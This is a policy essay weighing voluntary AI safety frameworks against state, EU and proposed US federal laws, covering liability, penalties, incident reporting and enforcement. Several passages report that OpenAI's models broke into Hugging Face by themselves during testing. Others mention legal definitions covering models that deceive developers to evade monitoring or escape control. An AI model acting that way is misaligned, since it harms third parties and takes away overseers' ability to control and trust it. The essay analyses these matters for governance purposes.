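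Complying with regulation takes lawyers, auditors and people to write reports. Much of this costs a small company about as much as a large one, but the large company can spread the cost over far more customers. Heavy rules may therefore protect the companies that already lead the market. In an interview for Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026), Huang suggested that some companies were hoping for rules that would favour them. He did not name them, but Anthropic and OpenAI had both urged Washington to take the risks of advanced AI seriously.

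Costs rise further if every state has its own rules, so Londoño (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, says a federal framework could help both consumers and industry, provided a single statute overrides state laws. Cato therefore objects only to certain kinds of law, and an analyst there can support both the White House accord and an act of Congress.

Large companies can also gain an advantage from voluntary standards if they write the standards themselves. Ingham (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations* that the smaller developer Cohere objected when Anthropic called in September for AI labs to set joint safety standards. Large companies can also influence what the government leaves out of its rules. According to Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, President Trump put off signing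 a broader version of his June order after reported calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders.

A small company can ignore a voluntary standard but not a law. This advantage may shrink if customers and courts begin to expect everyone to follow the standard. Lawmakers could also spare small companies by regulating only frontier developers. Huang has a commercial reason to oppose rules that might slow AI companies down, because Nvidia earns more when they buy more chips. That does not make him wrong, but he raises the same kind of suspicion about others' motives.

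### Competition with China

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that President Trump describes AI as a race between the United States and China in which there is no "second place". Huang also warns that America could lose its competitive edge if it overreacts to AI's risks. The argument assumes that safety laws would slow American developers, that Chinese developers would not slow down too, and that losing the lead would be worse than the risks the laws were meant to reduce.

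The strength of this argument depends on how long a law would delay new models. The president also said that America was "leading by a lot", and a country with a large lead can spend a few weeks on testing without losing it. A law that made every new model wait a year for a licence could put that lead at risk.

Some safety rules could even help preserve America's lead. In July 2026 the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of developing its model Kimi by "distilling" Anthropic's technology, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Requirements to protect models from theft and copying would put some burden on American companies, but might set back their Chinese rivals more.

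Safety does not depend only on who wins. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has argued that cyberattacks and uncontrolled algorithms threaten both countries, according to InternetUA. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Supporters of the China argument can answer that the channel does not oblige China to limit anything. The president also said he had not really wanted to cooperate even that much.

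A company that kept a voluntary promise to pause development would lose as much time as one required by law to pause. Someone who rejects legal limits because of competition with China should therefore reject serious voluntary limits too, unless they expect companies to drop those limits when a rival catches up.

### Crimes and accidents under existing law

Using AI to commit a crime is already illegal. Before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, a political consultant used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice in phone calls that discouraged people from voting. Regulators applied a 1991 law against unsolicited recorded calls. Wildeford recounts that the case led to fines of $6 million for the consultant and $1 million for the company that transmitted the calls. The June executive order takes the same approach by telling agencies to prioritize prosecuting AI-enabled cyberattacks (Levi, Ridgway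 and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*). Huang thinks product liability law already covers AI's risks.

The robocall case was fairly simple because a person had decided to deceive voters. In the Hugging Face case, an AI system broke into the company's systems by itself during a test. A class-action lawsuit now accuses OpenAI of violating a California computer crime law. According to Duball, the plaintiffs argue that the system's autonomy is no defence, and they cite California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. If that argument succeeds, it will be partly because California passed a new AI law. Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that it was unclear which laws apply to harm from chatbots.

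Negligence law is more adaptable because it does not require anyone to have intended harm. An injured person has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their injury. Wildeford summarises three cases from a study of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) by van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung: a company carelessly develops an AI that creates a destructive computer worm, an AI pursues its goal in a harmful way, and a company fails to set up reasonable safeguards against misuse.

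Published commitments matter here because courts often look at what similar companies do when deciding what "reasonable care" means. Suppose a developer releases a model without testing it for biological dangers, and somebody uses it to make a weapon. A victim's lawyer could cite competitors' safety frameworks as evidence that experts considered such tests necessary and that companies could afford them. If the developer had published its own framework, the lawyer could use it to show that the company knew about the danger and had thought of a precaution. A voluntary promise can therefore gain some legal force without new legislation.

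A commitment is only evidence of what counts as reasonable care, though. A court could decide that the whole industry had been careless, or that a company had acted reasonably even though it fell short of its own unusually strict policy. The possibility of lawsuits also gives companies a reason to promise less. A lawyer advising a frontier developer would probably prefer a promise of "meaningful" safeguards to a specific number that a plaintiff could later quote.

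### Where liability stops working

Lawsuits are a weak deterrent when the possible harm is larger than the company's assets. If a company worth $50 billion has a model with a one in a thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $1 billion, and society would benefit if the company spent up to that much to remove the risk. But the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only $50 million. The harms that OpenAI's framework classifies as severe could cost more than many AI companies could pay.

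Insurance could partly solve this. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer, owned by the frontier AI companies it covers. Since the companies' own money would be at stake, the insurer would enforce standards, have members review each other's incidents, and pay for shared safety research. Mutual insurance would make more money available for victims, but a large enough disaster would exhaust any fund.

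Harm can also be hard to trace. A terrorist might use several models as well as textbooks, and a victim would have to prove that one model made the difference. Sharma found that plaintiffs have had little success against technology companies even in less complicated cases.

Some harms, such as death, cannot be compensated with money. Wildeford gives the example of a Pennsylvania dam that collapsed in 1911, killing 78 people and leading to the state's first dam safety law. He points out that if the collapse had killed everyone on Earth, nobody would have been left to write that law.

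Supporters can reply that liability is meant to make companies careful beforehand, and that it does this for most ordinary accidents. That seems right, but companies wrote their safety frameworks mainly to prevent catastrophes, where liability does the least to make them careful.

### What supporters think is missing

In Cato's assessment, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation but says that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. In other writing that month, he discusses three matters that the accord's four measures do not settle: who should pay when AI causes harm (Londoño, 2026, *Letter to the Editor*), whether federal law should override state laws, and what should limit the government's power over AI companies.

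The president has also accepted that somebody should watch the companies. On the day of the accord he suggested a committee of about ten people to oversee "the whole enterprise". But a committee without legal powers could do little about a company that ignored it. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

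People who would wait for proof that AI is dangerous before regulating it also need to say what would count as proof. In July, Huang urged policymakers not to restrict AI over scenarios that had not happened. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face the same month, and in September he attributed AI's security problems to products that had not been ready for release. He saw the break-ins as a reason for better engineering, while others took them as proof that companies needed outside control. The accord leaves open what kind of event should lead to a law, whereas the companies' own if-then commitments at least name the AI abilities that are supposed to make them act.

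## The view that commitments should come first and law should follow

An if-then commitment already names a danger and the safeguards it calls for, so a legislature could turn one into law without much rewriting. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2024), Holden Karnofsky argued for doing this in stages. His example was a model that could walk a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to make sure that consumers could not easily get such help from it, and would delay the model if that safeguard was not ready.

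Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, wanted companies to adopt these commitments without waiting for regulators to enforce them. The companies would in effect test a draft of the regulation and have to plan which safeguards they needed and by when. METR, which OpenAI credits with first proposing responsible scaling policies, likewise did not intend them as a substitute for regulation.

Wildeford describes how voluntary commitments can become law in stages. First, a single company writes an internal policy. Governments and companies then agree on broad goals, as they did in Seoul, and the practices that work become customary in the industry. If some companies ignore the custom, or it proves too weak, a legislature makes it compulsory and may add to it. He compares this to aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through their trade associations and federal regulators later built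 on them.

Aviation only partly supports the argument. American law has required licences for pilots and certificates for aircraft since 1926, when the passenger airline business had barely begun, so custom and law developed together. Wildeford also points out that aviation had decades to develop its standards, and he doubts there will be as much time for AI.

People who hold this view also worry about rules written too early, but they treat the voluntary stage as temporary, so they must explain how it ends. A legislator who is satisfied with a company's promises may see no need for a law. Wildeford answers that voluntary commitments carry an implicit threat, since a company that breaks one risks public anger and government action. He adds that this works only if governments and the public pay attention.

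### Anthropic's theory and its own verdict

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of how one company's policy was supposed to lead to wider rules. In February 2026, when it released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic listed four ways in which it had hoped the policy would work:

- Inside the company, safeguards would become a requirement for training and launching models, so staff would develop them faster.
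- Other companies would adopt similar policies in a "race to the top", and these would become industry standards or inform laws.
- When a model reached a threshold, Anthropic would add the safeguards itself and use its evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act too.
- By the time models reached the highest thresholds, where one company could not manage the safeguards alone, the world would see the danger and governments would help.

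Anthropic judged that the first two had largely worked. To meet its ASL-3 standard, it built more accurate software for blocking dangerous biological and chemical content, and put the whole standard into effect in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks. Anthropic says this took a few months, although Google DeepMind's framework appeared about eight months after Anthropic's. California, New York and the European Union then began requiring developers to have such frameworks.

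Nobody can check what Anthropic would have built without its policy, so the evidence for the policy's effect inside the company is mostly Anthropic's own account. The spread of frameworks is much better documented because the frameworks and the laws are public.

The other two hopes mostly failed. Tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, and a company that was unsure about its own model had a weak case for telling others to act. Meanwhile, the US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and economic growth. The safeguards for the highest levels also could not yet be achieved. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND concluded that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

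Anthropic could have defined those higher safeguards loosely enough to meet them, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose, so its policy now separates its own plans from its advice to the industry. It also began publishing a roadmap of safety goals. These are not hard commitments, but Anthropic will publicly grade its progress towards them. One goal is to propose a "regulatory ladder", a set of government policies that become stricter as risk grows.

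Anthropic made its most demanding promises hoping that governments would step in before it had to keep them. When they didn't, it reduced what it promised to do on its own. A company that starts with voluntary commitments may therefore promise the least when the danger is greatest, unless laws are passed in time.

Part of the verdict soon looked dated. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, recounts that the White House then briefly explored having the government review such models before release. This was close to what Anthropic had hoped its thresholds would achieve. But officials were reacting to what a model had done rather than to a threshold a company had set in advance, and the order they produced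 in June was voluntary.

### The laws in three states and Europe

State legislatures have gone further than Congress, which has several proposals but no law. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have placed duties on AI developers and operators of large computing clusters, and required developers to be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, later introduced a lighter bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

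SB 53 is a transparency law that makes companies publish their safety frameworks and report incidents, but leaves the content of the safeguards largely to them. The legislature justified it much as Wildeford would have predicted. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), states that the major developers had already made frameworks an "industry best practice", but that some were not disclosing enough.

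New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, she signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 that replaced the main text with one much closer to California's law (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), becoming the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI companies (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

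The European Union did the opposite and passed the law first. Its AI Act set a broad requirement that companies with the most capable general-purpose models assess and reduce serious risks, and a Code of Practice then filled in the details. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties in the act bind companies either way. According to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Christoph (2026) writes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the main incentive to sign is that signatories can expect more trust from the European Commission and fewer requests for information.

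| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 for the framework and audit | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Who needs a framework | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California | Providers of models trained on at least 10²⁵ operations, or of smaller models the Commission designates |
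| What they publish | The framework, and a report with each new model | Same as California | Same as California, plus a summary and redacted copy of a yearly audit | A summary of the framework |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
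| Highest main penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it | The Attorney General | The Attorney General, with an office in the Department of Financial Services | The Attorney General, with the state's emergency management agency | The European Commission, through its AI Office |

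An "operation" is one calculation during training, so the threshold measures how much computing went into a model. Outsiders can't easily check this amount. According to CSIS, by May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking only three models above 10²⁶ operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. That count probably misses some models, because companies seldom disclose how much computing they used. Anthropic was not on the list, but it has published a compliance framework.

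The state laws also require frontier developers with less revenue to publish basic information about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risks. But the main penalties in all three states are fines that apply only to large developers.

It is far from certain that the voluntary frameworks caused these laws. CSIS thinks the laws and the company policies developed together, because many of the same companies, researchers and campaign groups advised on all of them. The states' computing threshold came from President Biden's 2023 executive order, not from any company's framework. California did follow the sequence Karnofsky and Wildeford recommended, but government helped a good deal at the start.

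### What counts as an incident

The three states define a catastrophic risk in the same way. A single incident must contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage, and the model must do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user.

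The duty to report incidents is narrower than it sounds. Developers must report the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model only if the incident causes death or injury or qualifies under another heading. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly increases the risk of catastrophe.

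California's rules would probably not have required a report of the Hugging Face break-in unless the models had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. There were no reported deaths or injuries, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The European code covers more kinds of harm. It gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for lesser harms such as damage to health or property.

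Earlier drafts of California's bill defined incidents more broadly. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists several late changes, including limiting some categories of incident to those that caused actual harm and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill.

### What OpenAI wrote to comply

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with laws in California and the European Union, and the document gives some idea of what those laws change inside a company. Much of it repeats the company's earlier Preparedness Framework. For example, the second of its three levels for biological and chemical risks uses almost the same wording as the Preparedness Framework's High level.

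But the newer document also covers "harmful manipulation", including attempts to sway elections. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier, and the European code deals with large-scale manipulation, so the law seems to have brought back a subject the company had left out. The result is modest, since OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, sets no levels for it, and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release.

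Other parts give the company broad discretion. OpenAI "may" seek advice from outside experts, and it will not release a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels" unless it adds enough safeguards. However, the document gives OpenAI's lawyers a formal role in overseeing updates, and the company must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

OpenAI splits its promises between the Frontier Governance Framework and the Preparedness Framework, which makes it less clear which ones a state could enforce. California defines a frontier AI framework broadly, as written procedures for managing catastrophic risks, so the Attorney General could argue that both documents qualify. OpenAI could reply that it has plainly named the Frontier Governance Framework as the one that applies.

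### When a company breaks its own promise

Suppose a large developer's published framework promises that outside experts will test the biological safeguards of any model above a certain threshold before release. After a rival announces a launch date, the developer releases its own model early without the test, and nobody is hurt.

In California, the Attorney General could sue the company for failing to follow its own framework, and the penalty could be up to $1 million, depending on how serious the violation was. The violation might not be hard to discover, because the report released with a new model must state how far outside evaluators were involved. Falsely claiming that the test had taken place would be another violation, unless the company made the claim in good faith and had reasonable grounds for it. The law also protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they report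 the breach.

The penalty section deals only with money, however, and does not let California order the missing test or take the model off the market. The smallest companies subject to the penalty have $500 million in annual revenue, and $1 million is 0.2% of that. For the leading companies it is a far smaller share, and an early launch could easily be worth more than the penalty.

From 2027, New York's Attorney General could seek the same amount for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Illinois will have the same limits, but from 2028 it will also have a better way of detecting violations. Each year, an independent auditor must describe any material departure from the law's requirements, and the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Even so, customers might use a model for months before the auditor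 examines it.

The European Commission would instead have to ask whether the company had properly assessed and reduced the model's risks, because failing to keep a promise does not in itself break the AI Act. The broken promise would be evidence in that assessment. The Commission could demand documents, have independent experts examine the model, require better safeguards and, in an extreme case, order the company to withdraw the model. The maximum fine is also much larger, at 3% of turnover, which Christoph calculates would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet.

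These powers became available in August 2026, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms. A set of amendments called the AI Omnibus left this date in place, though it postponed the act's rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 or later, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Commission prefers to begin with technical discussions, so its first response to the skipped test would probably be a meeting. If the company then offered to carry out the test, the Commission could accept the offer and make it legally binding, turning a voluntary commitment into a legal duty for that company without a new statute. Christoph doubts that the AI Office has enough staff to do this often.

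Now suppose the company weakens its framework before the launch, replacing the promise that experts "will" test the safeguards with a statement that they "may" do so where appropriate. In all three states it would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve the change, and the laws do not say what makes a justification good enough. If the company then skips the test, it has probably not broken a promise.

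The 30-day period could let a company change its framework, release the model and explain the change afterwards. An attorney general might argue that the old version still applied until the company published the new one. Changing the framework would help the company less in Europe, because its duties under the AI Act would stay the same.

Anthropic loosened its policy in February 2026, less than two months after California's law took effect, and published a long explanation. The law may not have covered the looser policy, because Anthropic relies partly on a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations. Either way, California could have required Anthropic to explain the change but not to keep the stricter promise.

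### Whether the laws reward vagueness

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. One company might commit to 500 hours of attempts to jailbreak each new model and complete only 450, while another commits to "appropriate" testing and spends 50 hours on it. The first would have broken its framework and the second probably wouldn't have, although the first did nine times as much testing. Before these laws, a company that broke an exact promise mainly risked its reputation, along with some possible liability, but now it can also be fined.

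The laws limit how vague a framework can be. It has to cover ten subjects, including the company's danger thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using models internally. New York requires the company to describe these "in detail". But a company can describe a weak safeguard in detail, and none of the three laws sets a minimum standard for how safe a model must be.

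Legislators considered tougher rules but dropped them. An earlier version of New York's bill would have barred developers from releasing high-risk models. California legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the bill passed. CSIS describes the remaining measures as the minimum that everyone involved could accept.

Supporters of disclosure reply that lawmakers can't write good standards until they know what companies are doing. If every large developer must publish its thresholds and test results, officials can compare them, see which safeguards are practical and notice who is falling behind. Publication also pressures companies that had disclosed very little, which was one of California's stated reasons for acting. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

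Illinois is the best evidence for this reply. Nine months after California's governor signed a law requiring companies to describe their safety procedures, Illinois required outside auditors to check whether companies follow them. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as part of a wider shift from documentation to verification. But the auditor only has to report whether the company substantially complied with the law and followed its own framework, not whether that framework would keep the public safe, so a company with a very weak framework could still pass.

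New York's experience suggests the opposite. Its legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025, but the final version moved closer to California's SB 53 after that became law. CSIS suspects a "lock-in effect", in which the first law to succeed becomes the standard that later ones copy. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also describes a common model emerging across the states. A shared model saves companies money and could make a national law easier to write, but it may also make states reluctant to require more than their neighbours do.

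The laws include some ways to revise them. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on whether to update the definitions of the models and companies the law covers. New York's new office must recommend any changes to its state's law in annual reports from 2028, and the Illinois agency must do the same from 2029. New York's office can also write its own rules, including new reporting or publication requirements for companies. It has no express power to set a minimum level of safeguards, so that would probably require another act of the legislature.

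## The view that only binding standards will do

The laws in California, New York and Illinois require companies to describe their safeguards but set no minimum standard for them. People who want binding standards think a safety law should begin with that minimum. On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, asked the leaders of the US Senate to have the government, not the companies, set enforceable safety standards for advanced AI. In the letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, they also asked for compulsory independent evaluation of models and a federal law that leaves states free to go further.

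Two weeks later the White House accord promised an external auditor for each company, but no government standards. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, the former communications regulator Tom Wheeler (2026) objected that the companies could still decide how much oversight they would have.

### Why a promise might not be enough

While OpenAI was testing its models, they broke into Hugging Face, which had never agreed to take part in the tests. Bystanders can't protect themselves from an AI product they think is dangerous by choosing another one, as customers can. Most of the people an engineered virus might kill would never have used the model that helped make it. Wheeler and Blair Levin similarly argued in Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) that without enforceable standards for every company, some will cut corners for profit and the rest of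 society will suffer the consequences.

People put up with many risks they never agreed to, such as lorries driving past their houses. They can accept this partly because an elected government sets the speed limit and voters can replace that government. Under the argument from consent, AI may therefore carry some risk, as long as somebody answerable to the public decides how much is acceptable. The argument would apply even if companies kept all their promises.

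Supporters of binding standards also distrust the companies' incentives. The Center for AI Safety cites Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who served on OpenAI's board and concluded that AI companies can't be trusted to govern themselves. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff compares AI with social media, where he thinks Congress failed by leaving technology companies to regulate themselves. Representative Sara Jacobs said in November, "No industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Her claim is a little too strong, since doctors do much of the policing of other doctors, though they do it through boards with the legal power to take away a licence.

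A promise also gives less assurance if the company can withdraw it. Suppose a developer promises to hold a model back until certain safeguards are ready. If the safeguards are cheap, the company would probably have built them anyway. The promise matters when they are expensive and a rival is about to launch, but that is also when the company has the most reason to rewrite it. Tech Policy Press' *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI* compares promises without penalties or a watchdog to a "handshake agreement".

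Governments can withdraw their rules too, as President Trump did with President Biden's executive order on AI. A statute is harder to undo because both houses of Congress have to vote to repeal it.

### What "binding" could mean

Suppose a company has just trained a model, and outside testers find that it could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. What happens next depends on how far the law goes:

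- If the law requires only independent testing, the company has to let the testers in and perhaps publish what they found. It can still release the model.
- If the government also sets safety standards, releasing the model would be illegal, and the company could face a penalty afterwards.
- If the company needs approval before release, the model stays off the market until a regulator is satisfied. The company has to show that the model is safe enough, so doubt counts against release.
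- If the regulator can halt development, it can step in while the company is still training the model or using it only internally.

The proposals in Washington don't fit neatly on this scale. Some would let the government stop a dangerous model without first setting a binding standard.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Who would decide what is safe enough | How the government could stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
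|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators, who certify themselves | No government standard | By persuading a federal court | Draft; Anthropic has promised changes |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verifiers | No binding federal standard | The Commerce Department could block it | Not passed |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | The regulator, when it approves a model | By refusing approval | Introduced on 3 December |
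| AI Risk Evaluation Act | An Energy Department programme, with outside evaluators | The government, under the bill's safety criteria | By keeping it off the market until it meets the criteria | Introduced in 2025, not passed |
| SAFE AI Act | Government staff placed inside companies | The government | The Commerce Secretary could block release, and regulators could limit development | Discussion draft |

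Anthropic had been circulating its draft bill in Congress before Politico published it in October. Hashim (2026) considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or models. To block a model, it would have to go to a federal court, which would weigh the harm a block might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups that signed the September letter, noticed that the draft doesn't tell the court to weigh the harm from releasing the model.

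Hashim does credit the draft with good provisions on company security and ways of handling automated AI research and models that escape containment. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the draft's wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and would change.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four co-sponsors from both parties, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the bill grew out of a 269-page discussion draft released seven weeks earlier.

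Under the July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a company's duties depend on its size. A frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outsider to check its compliance each year. One with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also need an assessment from a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the safeguards were adequate, which is more than the auditor in Illinois has to do.

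The bill defines "adequate" to mean that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A model that would probably bring $50 billion in benefits but had a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage could pass, because the expected damage is $10 billion. It could pass even if the company's customers received most of the benefits and strangers suffered most of the damage. Although an elected Congress would have chosen this test, private verifiers would apply it.

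The thresholds have a weakness too. The Commerce Department could raise the levels of computing power, revenue and spending at which the law applies, but it couldn't lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

The July bill would have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment in some circumstances, and it would have overridden state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan's revised version does not override stronger state laws, but Obernolte has not formally joined it.

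### Approval before release, and limits on development

Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring approval before a company could release an advanced model. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's older *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would also keep a model off the market until it met safety criteria, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). Opponents have blocked a bill to create an AI Safety Board that would have had access to models for 45 days before release. The board would have had time to find a danger, but access alone doesn't give officials the power to stop a release.

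The SAFE AI Act comes from Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and the Republican Celeste Maloy. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the new proposals. Under the bill, government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release. Developers would be liable for unintended harm their models caused to third parties, which would probably have made a case like Hugging Face's much simpler.

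Regulators could also require a company to limit how quickly its models' abilities grow, or how much computing power and other resources it uses to develop them. They could require a certain amount of human oversight, which would in effect forbid fully automated AI research. No earlier bill had dealt with such research directly. Most of these measures would not take effect for 18 months, so until then the government would depend mainly on an emergency power to halt models.

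None of these proposals is law. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September. In the same week, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that there was still no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

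Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing another bill. People who spoke to Gold (2026) for *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* thought it was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Any bill not passed before the new Congress begins on 3 January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Why California's governor vetoed SB 1047

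California came close to enacting a stricter law two years earlier. SB 1047 originally proposed a state division that could write and enforce standards for AI developers, as CEPA's *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI* recounts. Industry opposed the bill, and legislators removed the division. The version they passed in August 2024 would still have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, and the Attorney General could have sued those that didn't.

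In his veto message, Governor Newsom objected mainly that the bill selected models by their cost and the computing power used to build them. A small, specialised model could be just as dangerous and escape the law, while a large one would face strict duties even when people used it for something harmless. Newsom thought this could give the public a false sense of security. He did not reject binding rules in general, and he agreed with the bill's author that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

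A year later he signed SB 53, which also uses computing power to decide which models it covers, so the objection probably wasn't decisive by itself. However, a rough threshold does less harm in a law that mostly makes companies publish documents. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability after the controversy over SB 1047.

### Broad duties or specific rules

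Binding standards can be broad duties or specific rules, and Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) compare the two in *From Principles to Rules*. Specific rules make it clearer what the law requires of companies and are easier and cheaper to enforce, but they go out of date and can turn safety into box-ticking. Broad duties better suit a regulator that doesn't yet know which precautions work best.

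Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with broad duties, watching closely how developers meet them, and urgently building up the regulator's expertise. They think the law should probably become more specific over time. Their advice assumes that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are still new, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices.

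This seems right, but it depends heavily on the regulator. If nobody in government could judge whether a company had met a broad duty, officials wouldn't know when to impose the penalty, and the duty would have much the same problem as OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk.

A law can already be specific about some duties, such as when companies must report incidents or whether they must give testers a version of the model that rarely refuses, without settling any scientific dispute. It is much harder to specify in a statute how many hours of effort a jailbreak should take. The July FRONTIER Act leaves such details to regulations that the Commerce Department would have to review every year, whereas under Anthropic's draft only Congress could tighten the requirements.

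### Would regulators know enough?

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed federal check on new models and concludes that it would be binding only to the extent that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had the staff and tools to keep up. An understaffed regulator would have to either delay models it hadn't examined or allow their release. It would also have to hire experts whom AI companies can pay far more.

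Supporters can reply that the job is fairly small. The institute counts roughly five frontier labs, and it suggests that the government could test their models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. The voluntary review scheme also needs expert officials, because the same centre and the National Security Agency carry it out. A shortage of expertise is therefore a strong argument for hiring people before the duties begin, but not for preferring voluntary testing to compulsory testing.

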